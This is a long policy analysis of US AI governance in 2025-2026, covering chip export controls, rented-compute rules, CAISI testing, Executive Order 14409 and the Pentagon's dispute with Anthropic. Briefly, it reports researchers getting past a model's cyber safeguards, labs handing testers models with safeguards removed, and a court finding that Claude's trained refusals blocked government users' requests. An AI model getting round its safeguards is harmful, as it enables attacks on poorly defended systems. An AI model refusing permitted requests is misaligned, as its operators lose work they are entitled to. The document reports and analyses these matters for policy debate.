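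The argument depends on developers' habits as much as on the chips themselves. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips and would have to rewrite much of it to switch. If Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they will do that work for Huawei, and this will improve Huawei's tools for later customers, who may be in Brazil or Saudi Arabia. Huawei would also earn money that Nvidia would have spent on research. As in Hamilton's case for protecting infant industries, an American ban shields the young Chinese industry from its strongest foreign competitor, and does so more thoroughly than a Chinese tariff could.

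In May 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and he called the controls a failure. But Nvidia's loss of market share doesn't show that Huawei could replace it. In June the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, a small fraction of Nvidia's output.

Some conservatives argue against chip export controls on more familiar grounds. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, asked Congress in his Townhall column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to leave chip provisions out of the defense bill to avoid harming the American chip industry.

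In August 2025, Sacks wrote on X that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, because rival models were clustering around the same level rather than one pulling ahead. If he was right, no single year's chips would be decisive, and the country should worry about which technology the world will be using in 2035. But if AGI arrives in 2028, it hardly matters that Huawei would have had excellent chips by 2035. The two camps could therefore agree on the facts about Huawei's factories and still recommend opposite policies.

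The case for selling chips to China has a weakness even if AGI is decades away. The plan to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia requires Beijing's cooperation, which Beijing has not given. Soon after Trump allowed H20 sales to resume in 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. If the Chinese government intends to replace American chips anyway, it may welcome a few years of imports while it builds its own.

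The case for denial has a gap too. In a long race, China could escape the controls by learning to make its own chips, so supporters of denial who expect a long race also need controls on chipmaking machines. The most important machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, and Washington can't restrict them effectively without some help from those governments or a lot of pressure on them.

Huang's own principles would allow a compromise. He told the senators that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country, which is close to what the GAIN AI Act would have required. Banks reminded him at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the bill. Faisal reports that Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks was citing.

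### The rule on rented computing power

Renting chips remotely was one of the last ways around export controls that the government tried to close, though in principle it was the easiest. In 2025, Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to extend the controls to remote access, arguing that China could get around physical controls "through the cloud". The House passed the bill, but the Senate did not.

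A scandal then sped things up by making chip sales much harder to defend, though the affair itself is no evidence about whether they are wise. Huang resigned on November 12, 2026 after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, a business executive whom American authorities suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. She used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese firms and that investigators suspect of diverting some to China. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board brought him back on November 23, after Trump assured it that Huang was no security risk. Huang testified that he had never given her confidential information, and had never believed that she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

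BIS published its rule on remote access on November 19, a week after the resignation. It requires a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The largest American training clusters have well over 100,000 chips, so the rule covers customers far below the frontier. BIS adds together data centers linked to operate as one, so companies can't avoid the rule by spreading the work over several sites. Companies already serving large Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

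The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that someone will pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The exemption helps American cloud companies, so the rule gives Sacks something he wanted while also satisfying the hawks.

In the same document, BIS formally repealed most of Biden's diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. The Trump administration finished removing one worldwide licensing system while building a narrower one with some of the same features.

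Officials were divided over the rule. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, but it wrote in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule (BIS, 2026). Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of being late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump left for Asia the same day, expecting to meet Xi Jinping. So the pace of the controls has depended on trade diplomacy as well as on officials' views of AI.

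The announcement called the products "super intelligence (SI) chips", the phrase the Energy Department had used for the Genesis Mission.

### The chip bills in the defense bill

Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year, so legislators attach measures to it that might fail on their own. In July 2026 they added three chip measures, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the measures (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026).

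| Bill | What it would do | Route it would narrow |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | Licensed sales and rented chips |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Smuggling |
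| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to align their own rules | Chinese-made substitutes |

Banks, who sponsors the AI OVERWATCH Act, gave it an 18-month time limit, which would cover much of the period in which people like Hammond expect the most important advances. Eighteen months is too short to hold China back for good, and probably too short for Nvidia to lose its place in the world market. Under the 30-day review, the president could no longer approve another deal like the one on the H200 without giving Congress a chance to stop it.

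The chip industry has mainly objected that the tracking bill might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who cosponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. But on November 30 the company announced that it would require foreign firms that rent out its chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. That announcement makes it difficult to argue that tracking is infeasible, although smugglers may still find ways to defeat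 it.

Scott, the last legislator whose approval the sponsors needed, gave it on December 3, shortly before the hearing. As of December 5, Congress had not voted on the final defense bill.

Several Republicans who otherwise support Trump were by then openly at odds with him. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Trump had called Huang twice during Huang's brief absence, and Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board. At the hearing, Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, questioned Huang's credibility and wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, moved to authorize a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear on December 17, and the committee agreed by voice vote (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*).

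### Whether the controls work

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the performance in the large AI clusters it tracked was in the United States and 15% was in China. It tracked only a minority of the world's clusters, and it counted chips by location, so those that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia don't count as Chinese. The gap doesn't by itself show that export controls caused it, since American companies have also spent much more.

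Better evidence comes from the Chinese labs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. A year later, in its report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. Admitting in a technical report that a product is weaker than its competitors is not an obvious way to win sympathy or subsidies, though a company might exaggerate such a handicap for those reasons.

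Smuggling has made up some of the difference. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. If a single company had all 140,000, it would have enough for one of the largest training clusters in the world at the time. Huang conceded to the senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, and wrote that no company can stop them alone.

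The most direct evidence on renting concerns Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models and usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Z.AI's delayed flagship model could slip into 2027 for the same reason.

How much doubling the interval between Moonshot's releases would help the United States depends on what the company does with the extra time. If it spends a year making an improvement twice as large as it now makes in six months, its rate of progress would be unchanged, but its newest model would be on average three months older than before. If the same improvement takes a year, Moonshot would progress half as fast and fall further behind with every release. Someone who expects models to start improving themselves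 next year may consider even a three-month delay worth a good deal of lost revenue, though it would be unimportant to someone who expects AGI in 2045.

The forecast comes from unnamed sources, and the total loss of access it describes may not happen, because licenses remain possible, small clusters fall under the threshold, and operators may lie about their customers. Early signs suggest the rule is having some effect. Data centers in Asia have been looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell 7% in November, though rental prices move for many reasons.

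Moonshot's forecast is also evidence against the earlier controls, because it means that four years after the first rule, a leading Chinese lab still relied on American chips that the rule was supposed to deny it. In July 2026 the company was reportedly seeking more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for its next, much larger model (Chen, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, 2026). This is awkward for both camps. The controls leaked badly, but Nvidia had warned that they would drive Chinese labs to Huawei, and that had not yet happened with one of the best.

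The controls have probably slowed Chinese labs by months rather than years, and closing the rental route should slow them further. The long-run effect on China's own chip industry is still unclear. Nvidia's financial results don't suggest that allowing exports would soon restore its former sales in China. The company has stopped selling its licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it took in $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

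### Whether a chip ban is precautionary

A chip ban is a precautionary rule because it stops sales before any harm has occurred. BIS doesn't have to show that a particular shipment helped the Chinese military, or that the buyer intends it to. The predicted harm can also be speculative, since the hawks' strongest argument concerns a technology that doesn't yet exist in the form they fear. A libertarian could fairly ask why officials who can't predict how AI will develop in the United States should be trusted to predict how chips will be used in China.

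Conservatives who support the controls usually reply that foreign trade is different. At home, they prefer to let people act and make them pay for any damage, but American courts can't make the People's Liberation Army pay damages. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce with foreign nations, and governments that were otherwise fairly friendly to free markets kept strategic goods from the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War. The threat is also easier to understand than the threat of a model that might turn against its makers, because China's government openly wants advanced AI for its armed forces. Officials need to predict what a rival will do with a useful tool, which is an ordinary task in defense policy.

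This reply gives a good reason for taking precautions against China, but they are still precautions. Other conservative objections to regulation also apply to export controls. A fixed performance threshold gave Nvidia a reason to design chips just below it, and Hammond similarly feared that a training threshold would become outdated. Discretion over licenses led to revenue-sharing deals that no statute clearly allowed, and a company whose chief executive could call on the president did better than its critics in Congress expected.

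The reply is also weaker for countries that are neither allies nor adversaries. A Brazilian company with no Chinese customers may now need a license to buy advanced chips, while an American competitor's subsidiary in Brazil can buy them without one. American law clearly permits this. But the Brazilian company is not an adversary, Brazilian courts could punish it for breaking a contract not to resell, and BIS restricts it because of what another buyer in Brazil might do.

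## Government testing of frontier models up to June 2026

Testing models before release affects what American companies sell at home, so it comes closer than export controls on chips to the regulation that the tech right opposes. The federal government had been quietly testing some models since 2024, and Trump kept the office that did the testing.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. In August 2024 the institute announced voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release.

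On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that the government had used national security to justify "censorship and regulations." He told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden flaws in foreign models and argue against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

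Much about the institute stayed the same after its name changed. It remained in NIST, relied on voluntary agreements and continued to test models. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Its leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, Quartz (2026) reported.

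### What an evaluation involves

Testers usually want to know the most a model could do for someone with bad intentions. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and a criminal may find a way around the refusal.

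In a simple cybersecurity test called "capture the flag", the model has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Harder tests place it in a simulated company network, where it must complete many steps in order. The testers try different tools and instructions, because a poor setup can hide what a model can do. IFP says they also have to read through hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it found an answer by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was faulty.

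By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies sometimes took part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

CAISI did this testing on about $15 million a year. Congress appropriated $10 million for 2026, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer.

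More money would let CAISI test more models, but nobody in the government or at the labs has a legal duty to act on its findings.

### How Mythos changed minds

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected companies access so that they could repair their systems first.

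Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute made it hard to dismiss the decision as publicity, as some people did. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the testers thought would take people about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

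The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because the testers gave Mythos access at the start, no one was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

In later tests by the AI Security Institute, a newer version of Mythos finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier version of Mythos. These results supported the case for government attention, since a second company had nearly caught up within weeks. They also showed a weakness of testing before release, because a developer can make a model considerably more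 capable without giving it a new name.

The federal government was poorly prepared. IFP says that the White House hastily formed a task force, and that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos.

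In early 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". By May 2026, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models. Mythos was probably the main reason, but Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) quotes a source who said that even before Mythos appeared, officials were drafting a plan for the Pentagon to lead tests of AI systems used by government.

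Officials could be alarmed by Mythos without expecting AGI, because the model and the vulnerable hospitals and banks already existed. This made it easier for deregulators to support testing as defense against a demonstrated threat. Forecasts of AGI mattered more in deciding what to set up next. Someone who expected models to keep improving quickly would want a permanent testing system, while someone who thought Mythos was exceptional could be satisfied with a temporary effort to repair software.

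### The May agreements and the "kick the tires" plan

On May 5, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Trump's priorities. The announcement did not name Meta.

The Commerce Department soon removed details of the new agreements from its website without explaining why. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked it to reverse that decision, according to his office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

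On the day CAISI announced the agreements, Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, proposed a way to build on them. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), they argued that the president probably could not force labs to submit models for testing. Of the three laws they considered, they quickly dismissed two, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would likely reject such a stretched reading of either.

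The Defense Production Act was a more serious possibility, since Biden had used it to require reports from labs. Ball and Frazier argued that the act's information-gathering power normally lets officials examine a company's records and property to find weaknesses in the supply chain, but does not clearly allow the government to demand a model and test it.

This still leaves the government considerable power to ask questions. Eight days later, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, proposed using the same act to survey labs every quarter about their most capable models, including those used only internally. If officials can make a lab report what its models can do, they can learn much of what they would learn from a compulsory test, though they would have to trust the lab's measurements.

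Ball and Frazier also left export control law off their list. In June the Commerce Department used that law to restrict two Anthropic models. A lab that knows officials can restrict its product has a strong reason to let them test it, although the restrictions do not show that the president can compel testing.

Ball and Frazier thought officials could get what they needed from a voluntary "kick the tires" period:

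1. A lab with a model that has materially new abilities gives it to CAISI two or three weeks before general release.
2. CAISI tests the model using publicly disclosed methods. If it finds that the release would expose important computer systems to attack, it tells CISA.
3. CISA's director decides whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", the legal condition for emergency help.
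4. If so, the director can use an existing fund, the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, to help governments and companies find weaknesses, analyze malicious software and hunt for intruders.

Taking the government's tests would give the labs some protection from blame. Ball and Frazier imagined a company releasing a powerful model days before the November elections, and losing candidates then blaming the company for hacked voting systems. The company would find that accusation hard to answer if it had skipped the tests. The labs might also cooperate to avoid a compulsory system later.

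The third step is the weakest part of the plan. Ball and Frazier argue that mass release of a model like Mythos could easily cause enough harm to count as a significant incident. But the law also requires the incident to be specific and imminent, and testing what a model can do doesn't show who will use it against whom or when. A cautious director might wait for an actual attack, which would defeat the purpose of testing early.

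CISA might also have struggled to deliver the help. Frazier and Rozenshtein reported that it had lost about a third of its workforce, around 1,000 people, to budget cuts and planned to hire a little over 300. Two or three weeks is little time for an understaffed agency to find the most vulnerable hospitals and town governments, let alone repair their systems.

Even so, the plan appealed to people who disliked regulation. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Turner Loesel (2026) of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, endorsed it as an alternative to government approval. He warned that China had begun with a simple registry of algorithms and ended up withholding approval from AI models until they reflected "core socialist values". He argued that an American president who could delay a product worth billions could likewise demand political concessions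 for releasing it. Courts would make this harder in the United States than in China, but a lab in a hurry might give in before a court could rule.

### The draft that Trump did not sign

Meanwhile, the administration was negotiating an executive order. In early May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the system he expected to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a drug before a company can sell it. Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, replied on X that the administration was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

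Agencies also disagreed about who should lead the tests. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described a struggle between the Commerce Department, which wanted CAISI to stay in charge, and the intelligence agencies. CAISI's staff did not necessarily have access to the classified information that would help them judge a threat. But Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, objected that intelligence agencies work in secret, so the public would have little chance to learn what they found or challenge it.

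The draft order was much milder than Hassett's comparison suggested. Under it, companies could volunteer to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the text, which included a statement that the order did not authorize compulsory licensing.

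Trump invited AI executives to watch him sign the order on May 21, then called off the ceremony a few hours before it. He told reporters that parts of the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March but still co-chaired the president's science council, had called Trump to object. Sacks reportedly feared that the voluntary reviews would work like licensing in practice and slow new releases, and that a later administration could make them compulsory. According to Kahn, Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and indicated that he would not oppose it.

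Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build competing models, also spoke with Trump around that time, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk denied influencing the decision and said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. According to another report, the signing was cancelled because chief executives couldn't attend. These accounts come largely from anonymous people who had reason to embarrass their rivals. One official told Axios that "everyone hates each other in the political tech space". Sacks's call is well attested, and Trump's public explanation closely resembled Sacks's argument, but Trump's own dislike of regulation may have mattered as much.

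In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) conceded the objections that a voluntary program can become a model for a compulsory one and that participating labs would release their products later than other labs. They also cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. With 90-day reviews, the government could have had all six waiting at once.

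But they thought that dropping the order would leave the government involved in AI through what Ball called an "opaque and essentially lawless" system, in which officials and labs settled each case privately. By Kahn's account, the White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, while it applied less scrutiny to OpenAI's wider release of a model that was almost as capable.

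### Executive Order 14409

On June 2 Trump privately signed a version with two notable changes. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes both. The government would have access for up to 30 days instead of 90, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the agencies must also consult the secretary of commerce.

The order's voluntary review applies only to "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and to choose the level at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision. Because the test measures ability, it should not become outdated as Biden's computation threshold would have. But companies cannot plan around a secret threshold unless officials share it, and outsiders cannot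 check whether the NSA applies it fairly.

| | Biden's order (2023) | "Kick the tires" plan | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models affected | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 on mainly biological data | Those with materially new abilities | Those above a classified level of cyber ability |
| Participation | Required | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model | Access to the model |
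| Lead agency | Commerce Department | CAISI | NSA, for deciding which models are covered |
| Timing | No set period before release | Two or three weeks before general release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |

The 30 days come before a company shares the model with "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose these partners together. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before everyone else, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. Companies not chosen as partners would also have less time to prepare for attacks.

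Most of the order deals with cyber defense. It required CISA to strengthen civilian agencies' networks and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could work together to find and repair software flaws. The Congressional Research Service observed that the order relied on existing money, and that the Treasury had not requested any 2027 funding specifically for the clearinghouse.

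Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Sacks overstated the clause when he described it as expressly forbidding such a system. It only prevents officials from citing that section as their authority for one, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws.

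### Reactions on the right

Sacks welcomed the signed order. In posts quoted by NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he called the shorter period "a game changer" because labs could comply without delaying new models. He also said officials had agreed to cover only large jumps in cyber ability, like Mythos, not routine updates. The order does not contain that limit. Even if the NSA respects it, the number of reviews will depend on how fast AI improves. Sacks can expect few such jumps because he doubts that a rapid takeoff is coming, while someone who expects AGI within a few years should expect many.

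Sean Cooksey, Vance's former counsel and a managing director at the lobbying firm BGR, thought Sacks had won on timing but "lost the war", because the government would still set the standard and help choose the trusted partners, and the review could still become compulsory.

Other conservatives supported the order because it was voluntary. In *Trump's AI executive order strikes the right balance between innovation and security* (2026), Larry Ward, who runs an AI marketing company, praised it for helping small businesses and hospitals defend themselves without making developers ask permission. He hoped companies would advertise their models as "CISA-certified", although the order creates no certification.

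Many populists had wanted something stronger. Shortly before the canceled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter, organized by Humans First, asking the president to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, 79% favored government testing and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, and people often endorse safety tests in a poll without considering the drawbacks. Still, the margins are large enough to suggest that Sacks spoke for a minority of his party.

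But not everyone who distrusted Silicon Valley supported federal oversight. The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026) complained that the order handed AI to the "deep-state bureaucracy".

Ball, who had proposed voluntary testing a month earlier, sharply criticized the order. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called it a de facto involuntary licensing regime and said he had argued this since Trump signed it. Mowshowitz similarly wrote in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* that a lab with a relevant model could decline in theory but would be foolish to.

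Ball's criticism is consistent with his own proposal, because he and Frazier had wanted a civilian agency to use public tests and had given officials no say in who received a model early. But their plan also depended on pressure, since they expected labs to volunteer partly out of fear of bad publicity and compulsory rules. Under either plan, a lab's freedom to refuse would depend on how officials treated the first lab that refused. Ball wrote his June 26 essay after the government had moved against models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and he took those actions as proof that he had been right.

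## The government restricts AI companies and models in 2026

The administration's conflict with Anthropic began over a contract, months before Trump signed his order on testing models. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model the military used for its most sensitive work. The military had used it, through the software company Palantir, in the raid to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

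### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that wording.

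Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Hegseth threatened either to cut ties with Anthropic and declare it a "supply chain risk", or to use the Defense Production Act to make the company adapt Claude to the military's needs. A senior defense official told Axios that the aim would be a version of Claude without any safeguards. A defense consultant thought Anthropic could challenge the use of the act in court, because the act speeds up delivery of products a company already sells, whereas Claude's classified version was custom-built.

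Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that legality was too weak a test for surveillance. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought current AI was too unreliable to run autonomous weapons, though he didn't oppose them in principle.

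Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called the request simple common sense. "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, he said in a statement that Common Dreams quoted. The Pentagon also claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the Maduro raid, but Amodei denied this.

Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They were more compatible than he suggested, because a department can depend on a supplier it doesn't trust. "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them," an official told Axios before the meeting.

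On February 27, Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. His department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and later gave officials up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. He did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

Up to this point, a believer in free markets could defend both Anthropic's right to set terms and the Pentagon's right to walk away. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose other contractors. But the designation also barred those contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon. Ball pointed out that no Chinese AI company carried the same designation, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* noted.

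### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise manipulate a product to spy on its users or disrupt its operation. The secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, though he can delay this in an emergency.

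In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon on September 25, although Congress seems to have had hostile suppliers in mind and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in its contracts. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on Anthropic's training of restrictions into Claude itself, and wrote that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation had also left officials unsure that it would work when they needed it. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the ruling that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the department considered authorized.

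Amodei had told Hegseth that his two exceptions had never prevented the Pentagon from doing its work. That can be true even if Katsas is right, because Claude's training covers much more than surveillance and weapons. But if the training is the problem, almost any commercial model would pose some risk, since other companies also train their models to refuse some requests.

A federal judge in California, who had granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March, ruled in August that the parallel designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She concluded that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI, whereas Katsas thought it had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term. The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand for now, and the Pentagon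 can keep Claude out of its systems.

The war with Iran probably made the judges in Washington more cautious. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, although Anthropic had shown that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The court called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a conflict.

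On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20 Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases don't show how often the court denies such requests.

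### The letter of June 12

In early June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a commercial version of its Mythos model with strict safeguards against misuse. It limited another version, Mythos 5, to selected users. Within days, Amazon researchers reportedly found a way to make Fable 5 perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked.

Officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw the model, and one later told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours ...", as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic described the weaknesses as minor and common to other companies' models. The government did not disclose a specific threat, so outsiders had little basis for deciding who was right.

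On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Exporters normally learn from published rules whether they need a license, but the Commerce Department can use an is-informed letter to privately impose a license requirement on one company for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Broader public restrictions often follow.

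Lutnick's letter was far broader than usual, requiring Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person anywhere could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

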